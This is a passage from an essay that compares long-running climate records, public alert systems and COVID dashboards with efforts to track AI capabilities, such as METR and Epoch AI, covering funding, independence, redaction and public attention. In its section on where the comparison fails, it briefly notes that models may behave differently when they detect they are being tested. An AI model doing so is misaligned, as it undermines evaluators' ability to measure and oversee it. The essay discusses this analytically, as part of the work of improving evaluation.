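| Working gas, used at the station | Longer-lasting reference gas at the station | 20–30 during use |
| Working gas | Reference gas at Scripps | 30 before use and 30 after |
| Station's reference gas | Reference gas at Scripps | at least 50 before use and 50 after |
| Some of Scripps's reference gas | Gas measured by the direct method | at least 150 |

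From 1959 to 1974, the Scripps reference gases drifted by 0.06 ppm, while the carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 14 ppm.

This care did not prevent a much larger error. Keeling had made his reference gases with pure nitrogen because oxygen might have degraded them. In the early 1970s, a comparison of several kinds of analyzer showed that the oxygen in real air affected their readings, and Keeling had to raise the whole data set by 2.5 to 4 ppm, roughly two years of growth at the record's average pace. The main findings survived because they depended on differences between years and places, where an error that runs through every value mostly cancels out. Keeling then made new reference gases with ordinary air, but he kept the nitrogen ones so that he could connect new measurements to old.

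He was equally careful about the people who took the samples. Only one member of each year's South Pole party collected them, after two days of training. The instructions were to wait for a wind of at least 5 knots, breathe in, and walk ten steps into the wind without exhaling.

At Mauna Loa, Keeling used only readings that stayed steady for several hours, because plants, car exhaust and volcanic vents sometimes contaminated the air. The best defence against a charge of cherry-picking is that he published the procedure in 1965 and that the averages agreed closely with samples from Antarctica, ships and aircraft, which volcanic vents did not contaminate. In a 1973 letter he wrote that such technical problems might never be properly solved "simply because they bore people".

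### Funders who called it routine

Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, originally wanted large surveys of the air and ocean every ten years or so rather than a continuous record. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested continuous measurement, and Keeling kept both men interested enough to get his instruments onto the mountain.

The first year looked unpromising because readings drifted and power cuts stopped the work for weeks at a time. The drift turned out to be a seasonal cycle on top of a steady rise. The cycle occurs because northern plants take up carbon dioxide in summer and release it in winter. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* points out that with a few points a decade apart, people could reasonably have wondered whether the rise was random or whether the later points were comparable with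 the earlier ones. Ralph Keeling, quoted in Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), thinks that convincing evidence would have taken decades if scientists had measured carbon dioxide as rarely as they surveyed the Atlantic's overturning circulation.

The program's success made it harder to fund. In 1964, congressional budget cuts shut it down for a time, and it would probably have ended then if Keeling had not fought for it. A year later he helped write a report for the president's science advisers, which recommended that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" continue the measurements for at least several decades. Within weeks, a manager at the bureau wrote to a Swedish scientist, inviting him to help start a bigger program, and left out the words about collaborators. The manager told Keeling that he hoped to free him from having to study the long-term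 changes so that, as a creative scientist, he could do something more interesting.

The same manager had asked what would happen if Keeling lost interest or could not continue. The question was fair, because the record depended heavily on one unusually stubborn man, and Sundquist and Keeling doubt that anyone could repeat his career under present conditions. But the bureau had not yet shown that it could make the measurements itself.

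Through the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had absorbed the Weather Bureau, tried to give NOAA sole charge. Support from the Department of Energy saved the Scripps program, on the condition that it make two discoveries a year. Keeling told this story in a 1998 memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*. The penalties were mostly his dealings with federal program managers. *Earth monitoring*, an essay in *Nature*, describes monitoring as "unloved and poorly paid".

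Routine measurement is hard to separate from research. Somebody had to be curious enough to find the carrier-gas error. The British Antarctic Survey's ozone program began at about the same time as Keeling's and looked just as routine, but nearly 30 years later its scientists discovered the ozone hole.

Keeling's steadiest income was a series of NSF grants lasting two or three years each. The arithmetic of such funding is discouraging. Fifty years of grants averaging two and a half years means 20 successful applications in a row. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of getting all 20 is:

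0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Now suppose two funders decide independently, either can keep the series alive alone, and a funder that refuses once may be asked again next time. The series ends only if both refuse in the same round, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%:

0.9975^20 ≈ 95%

Real funders are not independent, because a recession or a hostile government can affect them all. Still, this is a good reason to distrust plans to save money by merging everything under one agency. Scripps considers the early 1980s, when the agencies were coordinating best, the most dangerous time for its program.

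### Two programs on one mountain

NOAA began its own carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa in 1974 and has run the larger program for most of the time since. Charles Keeling argued that carbon dioxide was important enough to justify two parallel sets of measurements at one place. Two teams with separate instruments can catch each other's mistakes, and one can carry on if the other stops.

The Scripps program has repeatedly needed new funding. Ralph Keeling said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* that he used to receive about $700,000 a year from the NSF and the Department of Energy together. After the NSF stopped paying, he cut staff and ran the program on about $350,000. By June 2015 he had new money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Eric Schmidt was then Google's executive chairman), the Department of Energy and the NSF again, which made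 the program secure "for the next few years", according to a message reproduced in Rabett's *Note to the Observent* (2015). Revkin's *A Vital Challenge* describes how Ralph Keeling has since helped to set up a foundation for long-term monitoring because federal support is so inconsistent.

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed no money for NOAA's climate research in the 2026 budget year, according to a budget document of 30 June reported by Eos, a magazine for earth scientists. Mauna Loa would have lost its funding. Although the two programs had separate instruments, they were less independent than they looked because NOAA ran the observatory. KVIA, a Texas television station, explained that if NOAA left, Scripps would have to find money to keep its instruments on the peak or move them elsewhere in Hawaii, which would interrupt the record. NOAA also does much of the calibration for other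 countries' measurements. Mongabay's *Trump’s budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025) repeats Ralph Keeling's description of NOAA's work as "the backbone of the global effort".

The 2026 proposal did not close NOAA's research office, which is responsible for Mauna Loa. The administration proposed eliminating the office again for 2027, in a budget that would cut NOAA by more than $1 billion (Dandan, 2026, *Proposed NOAA cuts could hit Pacific weather forecasts, fisheries and coral programs*). In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill that rejects the closure. According to *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather* (Gerard, 2026), the bill would keep most of the office's programs at the same funding or slightly more. The draft still had to pass the Senate and the House and get the president's signature,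 and funding the office does not guarantee funding for any one station.

Efforts to keep other records going have had mixed results. *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that Congress rescued a federally funded ocean research network in June 2026. Two months later, *San Diego researchers are about to lose a way to track climate* (Kay and Murga, 2026) reported that federal money for Scripps's ocean-monitoring robots was about to run out. Famous records seem easier to defend, but even the most famous graph in climate science has needed defending two years in a row.

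### Thermometers that move

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so its yearly average at Mauna Loa is close to the global average. One station cannot measure global temperature, because the temperature in Hawaii is a poor guide to the temperature in Siberia. Climate scientists therefore combine measurements from land stations, ships and buoys, after accounting for changes in the instruments.

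Suppose a weather station moves from a town to a cooler airfield. Its average falls from 12.0 °C to 11.3 °C, while stations nearby warm by 0.1 °C. Judging by the nearby stations, it would have read 12.1 °C had it stayed in town, so the move lowered its readings by 0.8 °C. Scientists usually subtract 0.8 °C from the older values, so the whole series looks as if the thermometer had always been at the airfield. Software compares each station with many neighbors and looks for sudden steps at only one of them. It can miss a slow change that affects them all, such as the growth of cities across a region, so scientists have to check for that in other ways.

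The mix of instruments can also change. Around 2000, automatic buoys were replacing ships as the main source of sea temperatures, and buoys read about 0.12 °C cooler than ships, partly because ships measure water that the engine room has warmed. If buoys go from 10% to 90% of the measurements, the average falls by:

0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.1 °C

This false cooling is about half of the world's actual warming in a decade. METR's trend has a similar weakness whenever METR replaces tasks, and so does OpenAI's internal success rate when its staff delegate a different mix of work.

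### A normal that moves every ten years

Climate scientists usually report temperature as an anomaly, the difference from the average over some baseline period. National weather services use a 30-year average, called the climate normal, and update it every ten years. The current one covers 1991–2020. In round figures, the choice of baseline does this to two record years:

| Baseline | How much warmer than 1850–1900 | Anomaly in 1998 | Anomaly in 2024 |
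|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1900 | – | +0.9 °C | +1.6 °C |
| 1961–1990 | 0.4 °C | +0.5 °C | +1.2 °C |
| 1981–2010 | 0.7 °C | +0.2 °C | +0.9 °C |
| 1991–2020 | 0.9 °C | 0.0 °C | +0.7 °C |

With a later baseline, the hottest year measured by the end of the twentieth century becomes average and 2024's anomaly shrinks by more than half, though no measurement has changed. The gap between the two years is 0.7 °C in every row, so a reader who sees the whole series isn't misled. But someone who hears only that 2024 was 0.7 °C above normal may underestimate how much the world has warmed.

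A recent normal is the right choice for a power company that wants to know how next July will differ from the Julys it is used to. It is the wrong choice for judging how far the climate has moved, and the World Meteorological Organization accordingly keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for that purpose. The updated normal is a shifting baseline with official approval, though at least it moves on a published schedule. (The one that Moore and colleagues inferred from tweets covered about two to eight years, so even the official normal has a longer memory than the public.)

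AI charts have the same problem when a company compares each new model only with its last one. That comparison is useful to customers, but a reference series should also compare every new model with the same early model, such as GPT-4 from March 2023.

### What critics made of the adjustments

Adjusting old temperatures looks suspicious, especially when someone lays last decade's chart over this year's and the 1930s are cooler in the new one. Critics of climate science have used such overlays for years to accuse government agencies of inventing the warming. The adjustments do increase the measured warming in the United States, where volunteers gradually switched from reading their thermometers in the afternoon to reading them in the morning. Afternoon readings can count one hot day twice, so the switch made the country seem to cool, and the adjustments correct for that.

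For the world as a whole, the adjustments reduce the measured long-term warming, which is evidence against the claim that agencies use them to exaggerate it. Sailors once collected seawater in canvas buckets, and the water cooled by evaporation before they could take its temperature. Scientists correct for this by raising the early ocean temperatures, which makes the warming since then smaller.

The best-known outside check came from Berkeley Earth, a project led by the physicist Richard Muller, who had publicly doubted the existing work. Its funders included a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who has funded much opposition to climate policy. Muller's team used more than 36,000 stations and a different method. Where a station's record had a break, they split it there and treated the pieces as separate stations, so they did not have to rely on anyone else's corrections. In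 2011 they reported almost the same warming on land as the older groups had found.

A dispute over the buoys ended the same way. When NOAA corrected for them in 2015, its estimate of recent warming rose, and the Republican chairman of the House science committee subpoenaed its scientists' emails. To avoid mixing instruments, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues then built separate records from buoys, satellites and diving floats. Their 2017 results matched NOAA's new version better than its old one.

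Secrecy did more harm than the adjustments. In 2009 someone stole and published emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, one of the groups behind the temperature record. Some of the emails showed the unit's scientists resisting requests for data, and an independent review criticized them for it. But the reviewers also downloaded public station data, wrote their own software and got a very similar temperature trend in under two days. Few people outside an AI company could check a disputed benchmark score this way.

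Some critics who had promised to accept Muller's results rejected them after seeing them. An independent check is still worth funding because it can settle a question for people who want to know the answer.

### Sixty-eight years of warning

The Keeling curve gave governments an early warning. Less than eight years after the measurements began, the 1965 report to the president's advisers used them to project future carbon dioxide levels. By the early 1970s, the curve had helped launch international research programs. It also made the cause easier to establish. Scripps shows that a single assumption, that 57% of fossil fuel emissions stay in the air, reproduces both the total rise and its changing pace.

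The record probably also helped move the debate beyond whether carbon dioxide is increasing. Very few people dispute the increase, though some dispute how much warming it causes and many more dispute what to do about it. Ralph Keeling (2025), in *Donald Trump’s war on climate science has staggering implications*, suggests that anyone who has seen just one graph about climate change has probably seen the graph of this record.

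Meanwhile the concentration went from 313 ppm in 1958 to about 431 in April 2026. (April is near the yearly peak, and the average for all of 2024 was 424.6.) The rise also got faster:

| Period | Change | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–2005 | 313 to 378 ppm | 1.4 ppm |
| 2005–2024 | 378 to 424.6 ppm | 2.5 ppm |

The most successful trend series in environmental science did not stop the trend it measured. Emissions might have been even higher without it, but there is no way to test this. By comparison, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible for the ozone hole in 1987, two years after scientists reported it. They had already started negotiating, only a small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. Fossil fuels, however, powered most of the world economy. The outcomes seem to have differed much more because of the cost of acting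 than because of the quality of the graphs.

### Who pays for the AI series, and who can edit them

Like Keeling in the early 1960s, the groups tracking AI progress have promising records but little institutional support. METR published its first time-horizon chart in March 2025, and its staff of about 30 has many other projects. Epoch AI has been a formal organization for about four years. One bad funding year or a few resignations could end either group's series.

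Keeling's funders could interfere with his budget, but none of them had a commercial interest in his results. Google DeepMind funded the paper that introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks Google's models against its competitors'. There is no sign that the money affected the results, and the best protection available is that the method is public and anyone can rerun the calculation. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark was a worse case. OpenAI commissioned it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open.

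Berkeley Earth's experience suggests that money from an interested party need not determine the result. But an AI company can deny an evaluator access to its model, whereas the Koch foundation could not keep Muller from getting thermometer data. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says the companies have provided access and tokens for its work. The plan for regular industry assessments in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also relied partly on information METR would have to request from the companies.

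Despite this dependence, METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's work. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, used material that Anthropic had shared privately and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because it had a small sample and coarse questions, and because of how it framed those questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

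Readers can check METR's reasoning but still can't check the privately supplied facts it started from. Redaction makes this worse. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review but removed nothing. It did redact some findings from METR's November assessment of the company. It may have had good reasons, since competitors could use details of how a model speeds up research and thieves could use details of weak security. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic redacted the findings for such reasons or because they were inconvenient.

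Redacting a result does more harm in a trend series than in a single report. Companies have the most reason to withhold results that are unusually alarming or commercially valuable, and these are likely to come from their newest models. If a company withholds its highest result each year, the published trend line will be too low. If it starts withholding them in the year progress speeds up, progress will appear to have slowed.

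The climate records suggest some rules that the trackers could adopt now, while they are cheap:

- Take money from several kinds of funder, including at least one foundation or government, and cap the share that comes from AI developers. Governments are not a safe replacement for the companies, as NOAA's experience shows.
- Agree on redactions before the work starts. The company should be able to remove technical secrets but not conclusions, and the evaluator should mark every cut and state whether the missing material would change its judgment.
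- Pay for a second team with its own tasks and its own human timings.
- Keep some old tasks in use after better ones arrive, as Keeling kept his nitrogen standards.
- Make sure somebody is paid to look for errors, such as the one METR corrected in its curve-fitting.

The second team is the most expensive of these and probably the most valuable. The UK AI Security Institute is a natural candidate, though a later government could defund it.

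### Where the comparison fails

Anyone with a good analyzer can measure carbon dioxide on any remote mountain without a company's permission. This is why Keeling's critics in government could threaten his salary but could not undermine his results. People who track AI need permission to measure many of the most important models, and they sometimes learn that a model exists only when its developer announces it.

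Testing AI systems can also change the results, whereas measuring carbon dioxide doesn't change its concentration. Developers can train for a well-known test, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Keeling was right to use the same method for nearly fifty years, but a benchmark left unchanged for five years would mostly measure how well developers had prepared for it, unless models had already saturated it.

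AI trackers can tolerate much cruder instruments than Keeling could. Carbon dioxide has risen by an average of just under 0.5% a year, so a 1% error would hide two years of growth, which is why Keeling had to obsess over reference gases. At METR's original pace, time horizons double every seven months, so an estimate that is 100% too high is only seven months ahead of the trend. Adding ten tasks at the difficult end of the scale would improve METR's chart more than measuring to another decimal place.

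METR's series also gets more expensive to continue, because its tasks have to get longer as the models improve. Once Keeling had his method, measuring the air got no harder from year to year, and in its lean years the Scripps program ran on about $350,000 a year. Timing people on 20 tasks that each take a month could cost more than that, and those tasks might be too easy for the best models within a year or two.

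## Holding attention when the chart is always there

Even if a series survives for decades, people may respond to it less over time, because responses to a repeated signal tend to weaken. Psychologists call this habituation. People can stop looking at the chart, stop worrying about what it measures, or stop acting on it, and any of these can happen without the others. Some habituation does little harm. Someone who already knows that time horizons double every few months loses little by ignoring METR's chart until spring.

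### Case dashboards and fear during COVID-19

COVID-19 is a good place to look for habituation, because governments kept case counts on permanent display while researchers repeatedly surveyed the public. Ismail, Morden and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a public COVID-19 dashboard in the Western Cape, South Africa*, counted views of one provincial dashboard over its first year:

| Period | Median views per day |
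|---|---|
| First two weeks, from 30 April 2020 | 13,903 |
| First wave, to August 2020 | 8,950 |
| Lull, to mid-October 2020 | 3,469 |
| Second wave, to February 2021 | 4,779 |
| Lull, to April 2021 | 3,140 |

A typical day in the second wave drew about half as many views as one in the first. But views climbed back to 10,984 on one day in January 2021, when cases peaked, so people still knew where to look. News coverage probably helped bring them back. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covers Wikipedia and Reddit use in four countries, concludes that public attention followed media coverage more closely than the spread of the disease. According to *From science to politics*, YouTube views and Google searches about the virus peaked in mid-March 2020 and then fell while infections were still rising.

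In a survey of 794 dashboard users, 76.4% said the dashboard had influenced their plans or behavior. That figure is probably too high for users in general, because the survey invitation appeared on the dashboard a year after launch and missed everyone who had stopped using it.

Phillips, Hallingberg and colleagues (2025), in *Are you afraid of COVID‐19?*, measured worry and action separately. They recruited 11,113 people in the UK in March and April 2020 and surveyed them five times over two years. These are the averages for the roughly 3,100 who answered every time:

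| | Start | 3 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of infection (0–3) | 1.51 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| Fear of COVID-19 (0–13) | 8.68 | 6.71 | 6.66 | 5.99 | 5.15 |
| Precautions (8–40) | – | 35.3 | 35.6 | 29.4 | 27.2 |

After two years, people thought they were as likely to catch the virus as at the start, but their fear scores had fallen by two-fifths. The sample was mostly Welsh, female and over 50, so the exact figures don't apply to the whole country.

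This looks like habituation until you consider how dangerous an infection was:

chance of dying = chance of infection × chance that an infection is fatal

*The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that 0.97% of infections in England were fatal in January 2021 and 0.06% in April 2022. If the chance of infection had stayed the same, the chance of dying would have fallen 16-fold, so it was reasonable to be less afraid. Phillips and colleagues do see a mismatch between fear and risk, because infections, hospital admissions and deaths were all high in the UK at the time of the last survey. But older people and those in poorer health were still taking more precautions than others, which suggests people were keeping track of their own risk.

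The same problem affects most of the evidence for habituation to COVID-19. In Germany, a given infection rate frightened people less and less between August 2020 and April 2022, but *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* can't separate habituation from the effects of vaccines and testing. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* (Stevens, Oh and Taylor, 2021) studied 1,465 tweets that linked to news articles. Tweets became less likely to contain anxious words as US deaths mounted, and the researchers concluded that frightening news had become less able to make people anxious. If so, the link between an anxious article and an anxious tweet should have weakened. No test found a significant weakening, and the estimated link between an anxious article and any anxiety in the tweet was, if anything, stronger in the later months.

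Worry is also a poor predictor of action. In China, severe anxiety fell from 12.2% of people to 1.2% within two weeks in February 2020, while mask wearing rose slightly, from 97.0% in late January to 98.3% in early March, according to *Trends and Factors Associated With Risk Perception, Anxiety, and Behavior*. *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?* reports that people in Taiwan became more worried but less willing to take precautions. The best evidence that weariness itself reduces action is an experiment with 1,584 people in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*. Making people feel less motivated lowered their intention to follow health advice, but the experiment did not measure their behavior.

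If a future survey finds people less worried about AI, someone would have to check whether the danger had shrunk before concluding that people had stopped noticing it. METR's reviewers thought in October 2026 that the risk was low mainly because models' abilities were limited. If they were right, less worry will need a different justification as abilities grow, such as much better safeguards.

### The terrorism alert that never went below yellow

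In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government began rating the risk of terrorism on a five-color scale from green (low) to red (severe). *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) cites polls from 2003 in which 73% of Americans could name the current level, 57% thought the system provided useful information and 9% had changed their daily routine because of it. So most people were paying attention to the alerts but not acting on them. That was understandable, since the government rarely told them what to do, though one advisory did suggest that businesses consider installing caller ID.

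The terrorism threat level changed 17 times in eight years but never fell to blue or green, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. Local officials gradually stopped responding. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but took no such measures for later ones.

This also looks like habituation, but Shapiro and Cohen mainly blame a loss of trust. In February 2003 the Bush administration lowered the alert level to yellow so that it could raise the level again when the Iraq war began. By August 2004, 40% of the public thought the increases were at least partly political. After the London bombings of July 2005, the government raised the level for public transport while admitting that it had no specific, credible information about an attack on the US. A month later it lowered the level because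 it had no specific information. A police chief who stopped paying overtime for orange alerts had probably learned that the alerts meant little.

A government task force reviewed the system in 2009. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records its view that the alerts had worked reasonably well for emergency services but poorly for the public. It recommended that officials:

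- limit alerts to the places or industries under threat
- tell people what steps to take
- explain afterwards what had happened
- justify keeping an alert in force, or else lower it

The task force's members split evenly on whether to keep the colors. Thomas and Ryan (2011), in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*, quote the task force's complaint that the terror alert system had suffered from "a lack of credibility and clarity". The government replaced it that year with a system that had only two kinds of alert.

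An AI capability chart has a similar problem, because leading models set new records so often that an official can't tell from another record whether this month needs more attention than last month. The chart can't return to a lower level either, because it shows the best score so far, which never falls. A risk indicator can fall, so it is worth showing one alongside the chart. An open data series should at least be easier to trust than a color that officials choose in private, since anyone can check why the line went up.

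### Eighty-five seconds to midnight

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock has a different problem, which is that it is running out of room. In 2020 the Bulletin moved it from two minutes to 100 seconds before midnight. It switched to seconds "to underscore the need for action", according to its *Doomsday Clock Changed* (2020). In January 2026 it moved the clock to 85 seconds, four seconds closer than the year before, as Interaksyon's *Atomic scientists set ‘Doomsday Clock’ closer to midnight than ever* (2026) reports. With so little time left, even a serious deterioration can move the clock only a few seconds, much as a better model can barely raise its score on a saturated benchmark.

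People still look at the Doomsday Clock. Ms. Magazine's *It’s 100 Seconds To Midnight! Can We Reverse The Doomsday Clock?* (2022) reports that visitors to the Bulletin's website rose from about 2 million to 4.4 million starting in 2020, though that was also the first year of the pandemic.

Americans' worry about nuclear war has not followed the Doomsday Clock. BB.LV's *Trump Made Americans Fear the Nuclear Threat Again* (2025) describes a YouGov poll in which 65% of Americans were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war, down from 69% in 2022. Over the same period, the clock moved from 100 to 89 seconds to midnight. This doesn't show that the clock failed, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had frightened many people in 2022. Support for policy change can also rise without much change in worry. YouGov found that 39% of Americans would support dismantling all US nuclear weapons, up from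 29% in 2016, though it would be just as hard to attribute that increase to the clock.

The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the clock prompts articles. When asked, in effect, whether it produces public outcry and radical change, he said "it never has".

### The lake that stopped freezing

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested a way to make slow change more noticeable. They recruited 799 Americans online and told them about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in 18 pairs, and both graphs in a pair had an equally strong correlation with time. After excluding people who failed an attention check or looked for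 less than two seconds, they had 766 sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Question | Saw temperatures | Saw lake record | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much has climate change affected the town? | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| How much has the temperature changed? | 6.6 | 7.3 | 0.32 |
| How much has the frequency of freezing changed? | 6.4 | 7.5 | 0.50 |

An effect size of 0.40 means the averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the lake record would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The effect is modest, but oddly strong for the second question, because people who had seen no temperatures thought the temperature had changed more than people who had seen them.

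The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 440 people, and again when they added a trend line to the temperature graph. In another experiment, both kinds of graph raised the perceived impact compared with showing no climate data, so the temperature graph still had some effect, though a weaker one.

A follow-up with 247 people used records from five real lakes. The average impact rating was 7.8 for the freezing records and 6.7 for the temperatures (d = 0.49). This comparison is more realistic but less even, because Liu and colleagues picked the lakes with the strongest freezing trends and then looked up the local temperatures. That may have given the freezing graphs an advantage.

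To find out why the lake record made more of an impression, researchers asked 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern suddenly shifted. The data changed at a constant rate, so there was no such point, but 73% of those who saw the lake record said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a shift also rated the impact higher, at 7.6 on average, compared with 6.7 for those who didn't.

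Their explanation uses a statistical model that looks for the date of a sudden change. If all dates are equally likely beforehand, then:

P(change after year i | data) ∝ P(data up to year i | old pattern) × P(data after year i | new pattern)

The model describes a pattern in temperatures by an average and an amount of year-to-year variation. A slightly warmer decade can be explained as a run of mild winters, so the model attributes much of a gradual rise to noise. It describes a pattern in the lake records only by the chance of freezing, with no separate setting for noise, so it attributes rarer frozen winters to a change in that chance. In simulations, the estimated date of the supposed shift was more certain for lake records than for temperatures. When the researchers set the assumed variation in temperatures below its true level, the model produced sharper shifts in those too.

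They call this model optimal, but it assumes that a sudden change happened and estimates only when. A model that also allowed for the lake freezing a little less often every year, which is the right answer, might not produce the illusion. The simulations show how someone looking for a sudden change could find one, but they don't show that people's minds work this way. Feelings may also matter, since replacing "Froze" and "Did not freeze" with the less emotional labels "Below 29°F" and "Above 29°F" explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear.

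### A yes-or-no list for AI

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a list of tasks that no model could do last year and that one can do now. With a pass mark of 50%, some of the mathematics scores given earlier would become:

| Can a leading model do it? | June 2024 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition problems (OTIS Mock AIME) | No (7%) | Yes (87%) | – |
| Research-style problems (FrontierMath) | No (1%) | No (25%) | Yes (98% on the hardest tier) |

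A reader can understand this without knowing what a logarithmic axis is. But the answers depend heavily on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 20%, research-style problems would have been a "yes" in 2025. The list's maintainers therefore need to set the tasks and the pass mark in advance, and keep including the tasks that models still fail, so that they can't make any year look dramatic by listing only its successes.

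Liu and colleagues ran all of their experiments on climate, so the case for such a list depends on an imperfect analogy. Their lake froze in some years and not in others, whereas an AI task usually goes from "no" to "yes" once and stays there. Losing the skating season is also clearly bad, but many people will see new AI abilities as good news. A direct test would be cheap, since Liu and colleagues paid each participant 40 cents, or about $320 in total for the first experiment.

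The bigger worry is that the display works partly by making people see a jump that never happened. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people," and both graphs do show the same warming. But higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because the question "how much has the town been affected, from 1 to 10?" has no correct answer.

A false impression of sudden change could do more harm with AI than with lakes. It is still disputed whether AI abilities arrive in jumps, and someone who thinks they do may see no point in watching for early signs. Liu and colleagues recommend showing yes-or-no data together with continuous data where possible, so the table above includes the scores.

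Some sudden changes in whether AI is usable are real even when the score rises smoothly. A company can't use an agent that gets the payroll right 60% of the time, but it might well use one that gets it right 99.9% of the time, and that change is what matters to the company.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the remedies for fading attention, marking such crossings has the best evidence, because that evidence comes from randomized experiments. Liu and colleagues' results support it as a way to get attention, but they provide little evidence about how to keep it, because each participant saw one graph once, for a couple of minutes. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect lasts or whether repeated exposure would weaken it.

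The evidence that personal relevance holds attention is weaker, but some of it covers long periods. Among the Western Cape users who answered the survey, 65.1% of those over 70 looked at the dashboard every day, compared with 29.5% of those under 30. COVID-19 was much more dangerous for the older group, though retired people also have more time. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the lake study began when Grace Liu noticed that people in Princeton, New Jersey, could no longer skate on Lake Carnegie, and that longtime residents missed it. An AI chart for nurses or translators could likewise use tasks from their own work. This would do little to hold attention on dangers such as engineered pandemics, which don't affect most people's work until they happen.

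Infrequent releases are not enough to hold attention. The terrorism alert changed only about twice a year, and people still stopped acting on it. Israel, by contrast, issued 578 specific terror warnings in 2005. Shapiro and Cohen argue that people can tolerate that many warnings only if they are precise, though they don't measure how Israelis responded. Since attention to COVID-19 followed the news, a sensible compromise is to update an AI series continuously but issue a press release only when a model crosses a threshold announced in advance.

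Comparing the present with a fixed past year has the least behavioral evidence of the four. The study of weather tweets suggests why this comparison might help but didn't test it. The comparison is still worth making because it takes one line of text and stays accurate even if it bores people.

A fifth remedy is to depend less on attention. France's terrorism plan, Vigipirate, attaches security measures to each level, such as replacing garbage bins with plastic bags, so the authorities know what to do whether or not the public is alarmed. The UK survey suggests why this might work. While the government's rules were in force, many people probably took precautions whether or not they were afraid. Fear and the other factors Phillips and colleagues measured explained 11% of the variation in people's precautions after three months and 31% after two years, when most of the rules had been lifted.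 An AI regulator could similarly decide now which tests or safeguards a crossing will trigger, so that someone acts even if people are tired of the chart.

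## Testing whether the public's beliefs move

Getting people to look at an AI trend chart does little good if their beliefs don't change. Nguyen and Fithian cite Steinhardt's argument that METR's chart could do for AI risk what the Keeling curve did for carbon dioxide. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned members of the public to see a real AI trend chart and then measured their views. The available experiments used written forecasts, political speeches and arguments about extinction, so they provide only indirect evidence about charts.

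### What a decisive test needs

A good test would randomly assign people to one of three groups:

- The first sees the whole series, such as METR's time horizons from 2019 to now.
- The second reads one sentence giving only the latest time horizon.
- The third sees a control chart of something unrelated that has also grown steeply, such as solar power capacity.

The test includes a control chart because any steep line might unsettle people. The second group, which reads one sentence about the newest model, is easier to forget but more important. A fixed record is useful here if people need to see the history. If the single sentence changes beliefs as much as the full history does, a news story could serve the same purpose.

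Everyone would then answer the same questions about progress, risk and policy. Some of the progress questions should have right answers, such as how long a task the best AI could finish in 2020 and can finish today. Researchers can pay participants for correct answers to these. It also helps to give people a chance to act, such as by writing to a politician, because agreeing with a policy in a survey takes little effort.

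Researchers should count gains in accuracy, and not only increases in worry. In the survey behind *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the US public's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was only two years away. Someone who expects that might reasonably become calmer after seeing METR's chart. (In Meikle's survey the median date for a similar milestone was 2040, so answers about timing seem to depend heavily on the question and the year.)

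Attitude questions also have to keep the same wording throughout the test, because percentages from differently worded questions are not interchangeable. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them, but many people chose a middle answer when they could. In one by Pew, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

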